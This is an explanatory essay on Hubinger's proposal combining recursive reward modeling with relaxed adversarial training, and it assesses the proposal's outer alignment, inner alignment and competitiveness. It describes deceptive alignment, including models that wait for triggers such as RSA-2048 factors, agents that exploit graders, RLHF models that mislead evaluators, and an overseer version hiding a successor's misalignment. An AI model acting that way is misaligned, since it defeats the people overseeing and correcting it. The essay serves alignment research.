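# Hubinger's proposal to combine recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training

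## The proposal, its sources and the four tests applied to it

Recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training is a proposed way of training advanced AI systems to do what people want without causing a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger described it in May 2020 as the eighth of eleven such proposals. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

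Under the proposal, developers train a model to maximize a reward learned from the feedback of a human assisted by an earlier version of the same model. The assisted human also inspects the new model for signs of deception or catastrophic behavior. The more likely the human thinks either is, the larger the penalty the model receives in training.

The two halves address different problems. People can't give useful feedback on work they can't judge, so the assistant extends the range of work they can judge. The penalty is meant to address the possibility that a model scores well throughout training while pursuing something else. The halves also depend on each other, because the assistant that helps with the inspection is produced by the training that the inspection is supposed to check.

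### Where the two halves came from

Recursive reward modeling comes from the AI company DeepMind. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) because tasks such as answering emails or running a business, unlike games, have no built-in score. In reward modeling, one model learns from a user's feedback to predict how good an outcome is, and an agent learns to maximize that prediction. The method becomes recursive when outcomes are too technical or unfold too slowly for the user to judge alone, and agents that have already learned narrower tasks help judge them. This approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues presented it as a research direction and warned readers against treating it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

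Relaxed adversarial training began with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (usually another program) searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves, and the developers penalize the model for misbehaving on them. But nobody can construct some of the inputs that matter, such as a future situation in all its detail. Christiano suggested that the adversary need only describe the kind of situation in which the model would behave unacceptably. Hubinger worked on the idea at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor, and in 2019 published *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which turns the idea into a formula for the penalty and examines the cases most likely to defeat it.

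Hubinger proposed the combination in a May 29, 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Claire Wang and Rob Bensinger helped turn the post into a paper that December. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) explained that most of the existing literature focused on whether a training objective was good, neglected whether training would produce a model that actually pursued it, and rarely compared approaches. Each of the eleven proposals therefore addresses both questions, and Hubinger applies the same four tests to each.

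All eleven proposals assume that people will build advanced AI with something like present machine learning. They leave out looking for a safer foundation or getting the world to agree not to build such systems at all. Hubinger explained the assumption that July in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, saying that surprises may well come, but nobody knows what they will be, so a scaled-up version of current methods is the best available guess and a sensible place to start.

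Hubinger altered the approaches in packaging them, and he cautions that the people who devised them would not necessarily endorse the versions he chose to analyze. Proposal 8 does differ from the DeepMind program described by Leike and colleagues. They let users comment on an agent's internal reasoning if they wished, and noted that this might be difficult if the agent's workings were hard to interpret. Hubinger builds that kind of oversight into training. Their basic description also has a chain of separate agents, each with its own task, although they allowed for copies of a single agent. Hubinger uses the single-agent variant and treats the agents as successive versions of one model. An objection to proposal 8 may therefore not apply to the DeepMind program, particularly if it concerns the penalty.

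### The assisted human

The building block of the proposal is a human with access to a model. Hubinger writes this as Amp(M), where M is the model and Amp is short for amplification.

Suppose a city official who knows little engineering has to decide whether to close a bridge for repairs. The official asks M what the inspection report implies about corrosion, how much weight the deck carries at rush hour, and what happened to similar bridges that stayed open. Then the official weighs the answers and decides. The decision is the output of Amp(M), and it may be better than the one either the official or M would have made alone.

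Developers can now use the pair as a teacher. Call the first model M0. They train a new version, M1, on what Amp(M0) provides, give M1 to the official as the new assistant, and train M2 on what Amp(M1) provides. If each round works, both the assistant and the teacher improve. The model can also stand in for the human on some questions, such as those where it is confident.

What exactly the teacher provides is a separate choice. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, drew up a comparison of Hubinger's proposals that makes the options easy to see:

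- In imitative amplification, the next model learns to give the answer that Amp(M) would give. The official works out a decision about the bridge, and the model learns to reproduce it.
- In approval-based amplification, the next model proposes an answer and learns to maximize the approval of Amp(M). The official reads the model's recommendation and rates it.
- In recursive reward modeling, the next model learns to maximize a reward that Amp(M) specifies through its feedback. The official judges how the whole business of the bridge turned out, and the model has to find the course of action that leads to a good result.

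Ngo pointed out that these place very different demands on the supervisor. A supervisor whom the model imitates has to identify a good action at every step. One who gives approval has to recognize a good action on seeing it, which should be easier. One who rewards results only has to recognize a good outcome. Leike and colleagues considered this a main attraction of their method, because the agent, rather than the supervisor, figures out which actions led to success.

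The drawback is that the model has more freedom in choosing its methods. An imitator copies the human's methods as well as their goals, whereas a reward maximizer adopts only the goals, as far as the feedback captured them, and may pursue them in ways the human would never have thought of. This could let it outperform the human, but it also means someone needs to monitor its methods.

Rohin Shah, who had given Hubinger comments on the work, noticed that most of the eleven proposals share this two-part structure. Seven pair a recursive method for getting the objective right with a technique for making the model robust. The recursive method is some form of amplification, recursive reward modeling, or debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. The robustness technique is relaxed adversarial training, periodic inspection by a competent overseer, or transparency tools,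 which show what a neural network computes internally. Two more proposals pair a non-recursive objective with a robustness technique. The remaining two limit what the AI is used for. In microscope AI, humans train a model to make predictions and then study what it learned, but don't let the model act. In STEM AI, the model is confined to science, engineering and mathematics.

The components are largely interchangeable. Five of the eleven proposals use relaxed adversarial training, and Hubinger says recursive reward modeling would also work with periodic inspection. Ngo thought one could generate many more proposals by combining the components in new ways. A general weakness in the penalty would therefore count against four other proposals as much as against proposal 8. Only proposal 8 requires an overseer whose assistant learned by reward modeling to inspect a model that learned the same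 way.

### Outer alignment

The first test is outer alignment, which concerns only the training objective. An objective is outer aligned if we would like a model that was actually trying to do as well as possible on it. The standard example of failure is an AI whose objective is to make paperclips and which does a great deal of damage in making as many as it can.

Hubinger applies the test in the limit, to a model that performs optimally. Shah had doubts about this because optimal behavior on a real-world objective can be bizarre in ways that may never matter. Arguably, the optimal policy for any loss function (the number that training is meant to reduce) is to tamper with the computer so that it reports a perfect score. If so, every proposal fails, and the test no longer separates good objectives from bad ones. The objection is fair, but it is less serious than it might be because Hubinger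 doesn't treat failing the test as fatal. Hubinger says microscope AI probably fails in the limit, but it could still be safe if other safeguards kept the trained model away from the dangerous behavior. It seems best to use the test to judge what behavior an objective encourages, and to leave open how far any real model would go in that direction.

### Inner alignment and deceptive alignment

A good objective is not enough to ensure that a model will pursue it. Training adjusts a neural network's huge number of values little by little, in whatever direction improves the score. The objective is used to calculate that score but is not itself written into the model. At the end, the developers know that the model behaved well on the training examples, but not what it is trying to do, or whether "trying" is even the right word.

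In an interview, Hubinger uses a maze to illustrate how a model's goal could differ from the one its developers intended. Developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow marking the exit, then move it to larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else. The model might get lost, find the exit, or navigate skillfully to the arrow, since going to the arrow and going to the exit earned identical scores in training. The last outcome is the worrying one because the model's competence carried over to the new setting but the intended goal did not. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that is trying to achieve the objective it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had described the problem for models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through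 possible actions for ones that serve some goal.

Hubinger is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal other than the training objective and behaves well in training because it expects this to serve its goal later. For example, the model that goes for green arrows might care about arrows in all future mazes and understand that developers are training it. If it headed for an arrow now, the developers would correct it, and it would then reach no arrows after its release. So it heads for the exit until training is over. More test mazes won't necessarily expose such a model, because it behaves well during tests.

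In the interview, Hubinger argued at some length that this is plausible. A model that learns from rich data will probably learn a lot about what its developers want. It could then come to care about that for its own sake, but its goal would have to match theirs precisely, because a near miss reduces its reward. A deceptive model doesn't need this match, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to comply with whatever it learns about the training objective. Since there are many such goals and only one correct one, a search for high-scoring models might well find a deceptive one first.

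Hubinger rightly called the argument speculation. It rests on counting the kinds of model that would score well, and nobody knew how training selects among them. It also assumes that the model cares about what happens after the current task, which standard training doesn't reward. Hubinger replied that standard training doesn't discourage this either. A model that has learned to value going through blue doors has no obvious reason to stop when it discovers that later tasks contain blue doors too.

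### Myopia

That last dispute explains the interest in myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard for the current task and ignores later consequences. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training to gain something afterward, and a myopic model would have no reason to do this. Hubinger hopes that an overseer could check for myopia more easily than for deception, which a deceptive model would try to hide.

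How short-sighted the model has to be depends on the task. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, divides experience into episodes, such as one game of chess, and episodes into steps, such as one move. A model that is myopic per step considers only the current move. One that is myopic per episode can sacrifice a knight to win the game, but it won't lose this game to gain something in the next. Imitation and approval are compatible with per-step myopia. Recursive reward modeling may require per-episode myopia instead, since part of its appeal is that it can reward results that take many steps to reach. Hubinger suspects that per-episode myopia is less natural and harder to verify.

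### The two kinds of competitiveness

The remaining tests concern whether anyone would use the method. Hubinger observes that doing nothing is perfectly safe but useless, because other people will go on building AI in whatever way works. A safe system reduces the overall danger only if it accomplishes something, such as helping with further alignment research, showing others how to build safely, or giving its makers a decisive lead that they use well.

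Leike and colleagues required that training aligned agents bring no disadvantage in cost or performance. Hubinger splits this requirement in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are separate tests. More training generally improves performance, but the gains tend to level off, and some limits come from the design rather than the budget. Microscope AI is the clearest example among the eleven proposals. Its predictive model may well be affordable to train, but more training won't make it take actions, because the design leaves all action to humans.

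## How recursive reward modeling works and whether its objective is safe

### One round of reward modeling

Reward modeling runs as a loop. The agent attempts a task, and the user gives feedback on some of the attempts, for example by picking the better of two. A network called the reward model learns to predict this feedback and scores the agent's other attempts, since there are far too many for the user to review. The agent changes its behavior to raise its score, and the user then gives feedback on some of the new behavior.

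Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns, from how to achieve it, which the agent works out. The separation helps developers diagnose bad behavior, because they can ask whether the reward model learned the wrong goal or the agent failed to pursue the right one.

The reward model has to keep learning while the agent does. In one experiment with Atari games, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model went up while its actual score in the game collapsed. The agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated, and no user was there to correct the mistake. Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming and consider it possibly the greatest weakness of their method. They thought better reward models would solve it in principle, but didn't know whether this would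 work in practice.

### Adding the recursion

The user can only correct mistakes they notice, and they may miss them if the agent writes machine code or releases a new gene into an ecosystem and the effects take decades to appear. So in round k of recursive reward modeling, the previous agent, A(k-1), helps the user evaluate the new one, A(k). A(k-1) might summarize a large amount of data, look up background, interpret A(k)'s internal workings, or solve a smaller problem the user gives it.

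One of Leike and colleagues' examples is an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. Few users could judge the paper alone, so they first train another agent to review papers. With a simpler task added at the bottom, and Hubinger's names for the models, training might go like this:

1. The user trains M0 without any help, on something they can judge alone, such as checking whether the numbers in a paper match its data files.
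2. The user trains M1 to review papers. M0 points out mismatches that a review missed, and the user takes these into account in judging the review.
3. The user trains M2 to do research. M2 runs the experiments and writes the paper, M1 reviews it, and the user reads the review and decides how good the research is. The reward model learns to predict these verdicts, and M2 learns to maximize the prediction.

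Recursive reward modeling works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps evaluate. Reviewing papers seems to qualify, since scientists routinely review papers they couldn't have written.

The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody asks M1 whether the researcher left out failed experiments, M2 can get more reward by leaving them out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for anything the division omits. But as the rounds go on, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and has to trust the agents with the rest.

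### One model instead of many

In the last step of the example, the "user" who judges M2 is really a human with access to M1, or Amp(M1). Likewise, the user who trains M1 is Amp(M0). Hubinger therefore redraws the scheme as a form of amplification. If R stands for one complete run of reward modeling, then

M1 = R(Amp(M0)), M2 = R(Amp(M1)), and so on.

Leike and colleagues allowed the agents to be copies of one model because training them jointly helps ensure that each one learns from the kind of case it will face.

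But using one model also changes the safety argument. A separate reviewer can remain a specialist that never learns to run experiments. With only one model, M1 has to be both a reviewer and the starting point for a researcher, so the system doing the narrow task of reviewing isn't itself narrow. The versions are also likely to miss the same mistakes. If M1 doesn't recognize a statistical mistake, M2 may well make it for the same reason, and the human gets no warning.

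### The limiting tree

To assess outer alignment, Hubinger asks what the procedure would produce if every round worked perfectly. The answer is easiest to see for imitation, where a perfect imitator of Amp(M) answers as a human with access to M would. M is itself such an imitator, so we can replace it with another human who has access to M. Repeating this step eventually replaces every model, leaving an enormous tree of humans consulting other humans, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

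The replacement doesn't work for reward modeling, because M2 maximizes a reward based on feedback from the human who consults M1, rather than copying that human. Unrolling the procedure gives M = R(Amp(M′)), where M′ = R(Amp(M″)), and so on. The result is a tree in which humans alternate with reward-maximizing models, with the newest model at the top and the oldest at the bottom.

Hubinger calls the alignment of this tree "a very open question". Nobody knows what even one perfect run of reward modeling would produce. That depends on how good the human's feedback is, whether the agent can trick the human into thinking it is doing well, and whether the reward model itself starts optimizing for something. The result could involve deceptive or otherwise malign optimization, and the same problem arises at every level of the tree. Hubinger adds that the models might value the final output differently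 and compete for control of the tree.

A commenter on Hubinger's post suspected that imitation and reward modeling would be equivalent in the limit. Hubinger replied that they would not, because reward learning copies a human's values but not the human's strategy. In the research example, a perfect imitator would write the paper that an extremely well-advised scientist would write, whereas M2 would write whichever paper earned the most reward, even if no scientist would have thought to write it.

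HCH isn't obviously safe either. Another commenter observed that human society is also a collection of humans, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Someone else pointed out that the people in the tree might search for whatever answer would win the most approval, which would bring back the original problem. Developers could forbid such searches, but the tree might then be much less capable. Hubinger thinks HCH with carefully instructed people is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. HCH keeps some of its advantage despite these objections, because developers can choose and instruct the people in it but can't do the same for whatever perfect reward modeling produces.

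### Whether the perfect case matters

Shah's doubt about judging objectives by optimal behavior applies especially here, because the tree assumes perfection at every level and no real system would come close. Hubinger's defense of the test relies on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once someone optimizes hard for it. An objective may work well for today's models and fail for stronger ones that pursue it more effectively. This kind of failure is much less likely if we know the objective would still be good when pursued perfectly.

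That is a good reason to want an objective that passes the test, but a weaker reason to reject one whose result is unknown. Because the question about the tree is still open, recursive reward modeling has no safety guarantee, and the case against it has to rest on something that could go wrong in ordinary systems.

### Agents that search for the grader's mistakes

Alex Turner, who had also given Hubinger feedback on the proposals, gave such an example in 2022. He imagines two children whose mothers want them to work hard at school. One child comes to value hard work, while the other comes to value his mother's judgment that he is working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to make his mother think he is working hard without doing any work, and what he values gives him reason to use them.

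Turner argues that an agent whose only aim is a high grade is looking for inputs that fool the grader. This makes ordinary grading errors much worse. If a hundred plans are equally good and the grader makes small random errors, the plan with the highest grade is the one with the largest error in its favor. An agent that considers a million plans will probably find a larger error.

Recursive reward modeling tries to improve the grader along with the agent. Turner doubts that this helps. He argues that evaluating may be easier than producing in general, but not when the producer knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to exploit it. Leike and colleagues base the recursion on the assumption that evaluating is easier, and if Turner is right, that assumption fails when it matters most. They would answer that the user keeps giving feedback and can correct an exploit, but this works only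 if the user spots it. They also cite Atari games and simulated motor tasks in which agents learned successfully from a learned reward.

Turner limits his argument to agents that are motivated by the grade. Training with a grader could well produce a model like the first child, which cares about good research for its own sake. But that wouldn't show that the objective is safe, because Hubinger's test concerns a model that really is trying to get as much reward as possible, like the second child. A model like the first child would be safe because training had fortunately failed to instill the objective.

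One reader of Hubinger's post concluded that recursion isn't worth the trouble, because it will produce whatever does best under the selection process, and in the limit this will be bad. The reader preferred narrow reward modeling, in which an unassisted human trains an agent for one limited domain and inspects it with transparency tools. When another reader objected that this approach lacks recursive safety checks, the first conceded that it appealed partly because it was vague, since it needs advances nobody has made yet and so leaves room for hope. The worry about selection seems sound, but it also applies to a single round of reward modeling, which selects for whatever fools an unassisted evaluator.

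Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this happening in a single round. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train chatbots on human judgments. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct.

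| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose although the outputs were barely more correct. The question-answering model got better at inventing or selecting evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set of tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazy. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably responsible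 for the misleading outputs.

These results support Turner's concern, and they don't depend on the model intending to deceive anyone. But they don't show that recursive reward modeling would fail. The evaluators were short of time and lacked the AI assistance that the recursion is supposed to provide, and the developers did not keep updating the reward as the models found its weaknesses.

### Whether errors accumulate

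Help from an earlier model could also pass on that model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors in A(k-1) lead to larger errors in A(k), or whether training can dampen them, for example by using several agents or training agents to look for mistakes. If the errors stay within bounds and reward modeling yields aligned agents, they think one can argue, as in mathematical induction, that the whole hierarchy is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps the user train the next.

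Whether the objective is safe depends mostly on the conditions. Christiano, writing about amplification methods in general, wanted alignment to survive both the step that strengthens the overseer and the step that trains a new model, provided the overseer is smart enough relative to that model. He expected almost all of the difficulty to be in one of these steps.

A formula illustrates the condition on errors. Let e(k) be the error rate of agent k, d the errors that each round adds, and r the average number of new errors that each old one causes. Then e(k) = d + r × e(k-1). Suppose d and the first agent's error rate are both 1%. If r is one half, the rate never exceeds 2%. If r is 1.2, it reaches 26% by the tenth agent. Whether errors stay low therefore depends largely on how often the human catches the assistant's mistakes.

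In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, asking, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or worked through a list of subtasks that Google's model Gemini had written and often already filled in. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

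Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help, and on those Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Gains on the questions the models got right offset these losses in the average. For detailed unsafe plans, which an overseer most needs to catch, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

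This is a bad sign for a scheme in which the assistant is an earlier version of the model under evaluation. But the comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the drop. These assistants also hadn't been trained on feedback about how well they helped people evaluate, as they would be in recursive reward modeling. The form of help may matter too. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them evidence without a verdict.

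*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal online content, provides some support for this. AI errors substantially reduced participants' accuracy, most of all when the AI's answer was nearly right. Accuracy fell less with "Evaluative AI", which generally presents evidence for and against several options, than with conventional explanations.

Models can also help people evaluate answers by critiquing them. OpenAI researchers had earlier trained models to summarize books by first summarizing their parts, and to write critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether criticizing a critique is easier than criticizing the original answer, and whether this still holds at higher levels of critique.

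Human accuracy seemed to improve with each level of review. On school mathematics questions, people answered 66% correctly on their own, 83% after comparing two other people's answers, 91% after comparing two critiques of those answers, and 94% one level further up. Much of the gain came from the extra work, since a majority vote among a similar number of independent answers reached 86%, but the remaining advantage is still encouraging.

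The results were less consistent when people judged the outputs of AI models that outperformed them. Across two subjects and two models, adding the third level of critique lowered human accuracy in three of four cases, by 1.6 to 4.7 points, and raised it by 7.8 points in the other. If these tests had 64 questions each, as the earlier ones did, the drops are only one to three questions, so it's hard to say whether the third level helps.

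When models did all the judging, critiques usually failed to improve on the original answers. On difficult questions where both answers being compared were wrong, Google's small Gemma 2 model found the right answer 13.6% of the time. At the next two levels, it did so 4.8% and 2.7% of the time when its inputs were wrong. This pattern is consistent with error accumulation, although models have become far more capable since then and may recover from bad inputs more often.

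In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the reliability of a whole chain of overseers. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent that is usually stronger. The overseer might have to find a hidden flaw in a program or stop a fictional AI from escaping. They used the results to calculate how likely a chain would be to succeed if each overseer, once checked, oversaw a stronger one.

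Every link in the chain has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. If each of ten links holds 95% of the time, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time. But adding links also narrows the ability gap at each one, and in some games this outweighed the extra risk. Engels and colleagues considered a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, at which the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven. Even with the best number of links, they estimated success rates of 9.4% in the escape game, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game and 13.5% in Mafia, where players try to identify a secret killer. The rate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random is right half the time.

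The percentages are a poor forecast for recursive reward modeling because nobody ran these chains, and the opponents were following instructions to deceive instead of learning from an overseer's rewards. The calculation also treats the links as independent, which is doubtful when every overseer is a version of the same model, because a mistake that gets past one version is likely to get past the next.

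## How the oversight penalty works and whether it prevents deception

Better grading can't reveal deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model does good work throughout training. The oversight penalty therefore has to depend on what the model would do in situations that never come up in training.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model misbehaves. Christiano imagined a model that could evade it indefinitely. This model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The model can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows what the factors are, so the adversary can't write the input that would expose the model. If someone publishes the factors after the model's release, the model will misbehave when they appear in its input.

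RSA-2048 still works as an example. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored the much smaller RSA-896 in September 2026, using the company's model Claude and some idle processors. On December 1, the website *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that factoring it by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder.

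In his 2019 post on the penalty, Hubinger generalized the example to any condition that is easier to recognize than to produce. A deceptive model could wait for text from 2030. Developers can type a false date, but they can't easily fake everything else such text would contain.

Hubinger also imagined a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. We know that RSA-2048 has factors, but in 2019 nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, so the adversary couldn't have shown that the dangerous input was possible. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude on November 20, 2026, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Developers can now use the proof in tests, if its 17 million lines of code fit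 in the model's input. A model trained a month earlier to wait for the proof would have passed every test that anyone could build at the time.

Christiano gets around the problem by letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. For example, the adversary can use the description, or pseudo-input, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", even though nobody can write the input itself. The assisted human, Amp(M), then judges what M would do on such an input.

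### Calculating the penalty

In Christiano's version, Amp(M) proposes a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to do something unacceptable, then judges whether M would behave unacceptably on it. M receives a penalty of 1 if so and 0 otherwise. "Unacceptable" means something worse than an honest mistake or a useless answer. Developers have to restrict which pseudo-inputs count, because Amp(M) could otherwise propose "an input on which M would try to kill everyone", which every model fails by definition.

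Hubinger replaced the restriction with probabilities. Let α be the pseudo-input that the adversary proposes, and x an input that M receives in deployment, meaning after its release. Then

penalty = P(x fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α),

and Amp(M) estimates both probabilities. The description "an input on which M would try to kill everyone" no longer causes trouble. M is certain to fail on an input that fits it, but if M is safe, it will almost never receive one.

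Suppose M advises the city official about bridges, and Amp(M) considers three pseudo-inputs:

| Pseudo-input | Chance that an input fits | Chance of unacceptable behavior if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is of a kind M has never seen | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| The developers can no longer retrain M | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.0001% | 90% | 0.00009% |

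A good adversary proposes the situation in which nobody can retrain M, so the penalty is 0.3%. If training then lowers the chance of unacceptable behavior in that situation from 30% to 1%, its product falls to 0.01%. The unfamiliar bridge, at 0.02%, becomes the adversary's best choice, and training has to improve M there too.

The penalty can be too low even if Amp(M) estimates every probability correctly. Each product is the probability of one kind of failure, so it can't exceed the overall probability of failure. In the example, if the three situations never overlap and M is safe in all others, the overall probability is about 0.32%, and the penalty is nearly that high. If M had a thousand unrelated ways to fail, the penalty would be a much smaller share of the overall probability. The adversary could avoid this by covering all of them in one description, but only if it had found them all.

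A rare trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, adds almost nothing to the risk from a single input, but a model that handles a million independent inputs has a 63% chance of receiving it at least once. Hubinger therefore offers a variant that uses the chance that a pseudo-input appears anywhere in a fixed set of inputs. Over a million inputs, the product for the RSA-2048 trigger is about 57%.

### Why transparency is the core problem

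Calculating the penalty from the estimates is easy, but making the estimates is hard because Amp(M) can't observe how M responds to the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger argues that Amp(M) might still predict the response. A condition can affect M's behavior only if M can test for it, and Amp(M) includes M, so it should have any information about the condition that M has. But the human also has to get this information out of M, which may withhold it. Hubinger concludes that Amp(M) must have more information about M than M itself has, which requires transparency tools.

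A long record of good behavior gives only limited assurance that a model is safe, even if the model isn't deceptive. Suppose a model fails at random with some unknown probability, and we initially treat every value of that probability as equally likely. If the model completes n training steps without failing, the chance that it fails at least once in the next m steps is m / (m + n + 1). After a million clean steps, the risk is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. If a disaster requires two failures, Hubinger roughly estimates that the 1% risk falls to 0.01%. These figures assume that deployment resembles training, but a deceptive model will look for differences between the two.

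Hubinger proposes that Amp(M) should assume M may be dangerous unless it can rule this out, so that a dangerous model can't earn a low penalty just by being hard to understand. But a safe model must then be clear enough for Amp(M) to be confident that it is safe. If no useful model is that clear, they all get penalized, and the penalty can't guide training toward a safe one. Hubinger therefore treats transparency as the core problem. Most of the scheme should work with good enough transparency tools, but it has little chance without them.

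Hubinger sketched two ways to make models easier to interpret. Developers could build a network with separate parts for its picture of the world, its search for plans and its goal, and then inspect the goal. Or they could train a model that only predicts and has no goal. One early reader doubted that capable systems would divide so neatly. Another pointed out that prediction may require planning. To forecast Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, a model might have to work out how Apple's engineers could solve a technical problem.

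### The penalty in proposal 8

In proposal 8, Hubinger applies the penalty to both M and the reward model. M learns its goal from the reward model, so the reward model needs oversight too. If the reward model develops its own objective, an M that follows the reward model perfectly will also pursue that objective.

Developers would then train M to minimize something like

loss = −(predicted reward) + λ × (penalty),

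where λ is the amount of reward they would give up to avoid a given risk. Hubinger doesn't say how large it should be, but the choice matters. With λ = 100, the bridge adviser's penalty of 0.003 costs it 0.3 units of reward. If fooling the official earns half a unit more, fooling the official still pays.

A penalty that applies throughout training could push M away from deception before any develops, which may be much easier than finding deception in a model that is trying to conceal it. If M were instead trained for a while and then inspected, it could become deceptive between inspections and would have time to start hiding it.

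The overseer has to be trustworthy as well. In 2019 Hubinger suggested using an older version of the model that people already trust. Suppose the developers trust M100 and expect Amp(M100) to detect deception in any of the next seven versions. Before training beyond those seven, they use Amp(M100) to inspect M104. They inspect M106 next if M104 is fine, or M102 if it isn't. Three inspections are enough to find the first bad version, and the developers retrain from the one before it.

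A reader of Hubinger's 2020 post described a way the oversight could fail. A new version of the model might suddenly realize that its goals differ from the human's and decide to hide this. When the human asks the previous version to help inspect it, the previous version might realize the same thing and make the same decision. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. He considered the previous version already misaligned, because it would become deceptive as soon as the thought occurred to it. The overseer would have to catch such a model before that happens, which he admitted could be quite difficult, though he thought a check for myopia might work.

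### Checking for myopia when rewards are long-term

Recursive reward modeling makes that check harder, because rewards for long-term results could rule out the per-step version. Any planning ahead is a warning sign in an imitator, but an adviser rewarded for long-term results is supposed to plan ahead, for example by closing a bridge in March so that repairs are finished before winter.

The overseer would instead have to confirm that the planning stops at the end of the episode. The adviser might recommend a temporary repair because it is best for this project, or because the official will then need more advice next year. The recommendation is the same and takes the same skill in both cases, so the overseer has to find the reason for it. Hubinger notes that if this proves too hard, someone may have to find another condition that rules out deception and that an overseer can verify.

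Nobody has worked out how to check a model for myopia. When a reader asked whether a program could test for it or a person would have to judge it by inspecting the model's internals, Hubinger replied that we don't know yet.

Reward modeling also affects both the overseer and the model it inspects. Hubinger worries that it may produce deception more often than imitation does. Discussing approval-based training, he argues that rewarding a model for human approval directly encourages it to fool the human, which could make it more likely to hide facts or obscure its internal workings. The same worry seems to apply to recursive reward modeling, which also depends on human judgment, because models have learned to mislead evaluators who were short on time.

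But reward modeling may be better than imitation at training models to use transparency tools, because a model can learn from whether its inspections help the human. That would make Amp(M) a better overseer. Hubinger leaves open which effect would be larger.

### Whether the penalty teaches concealment

A reader of the 2019 post objected that the penalty could make things worse. If training would otherwise produce a dangerous model, adding the overseer's verdict to the training loss might make the model safe, or it might only make the model look safe to the overseer. In the second case, training would remove the evidence the developers needed to recognize the danger.

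Hubinger called this one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer's verdict only has to be reliable until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, the model isn't trying to trick anyone, and the only danger is that training will overfit by exploiting accidental flaws in the verdict. Hubinger thought this was solvable, particularly if the overseer enforces something easy to verify, such as myopia.

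Overfitting can do a lot of damage by itself, as it did when Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model. Hubinger acknowledged in the 2020 paper that the penalty might produce models with obscure internals that pass oversight simply because training selected them for passing. His 2022 post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* distinguishes tools that work for inspecting a model from tools that keep working when developers train on their results, and Proposal 8 needs the second kind.

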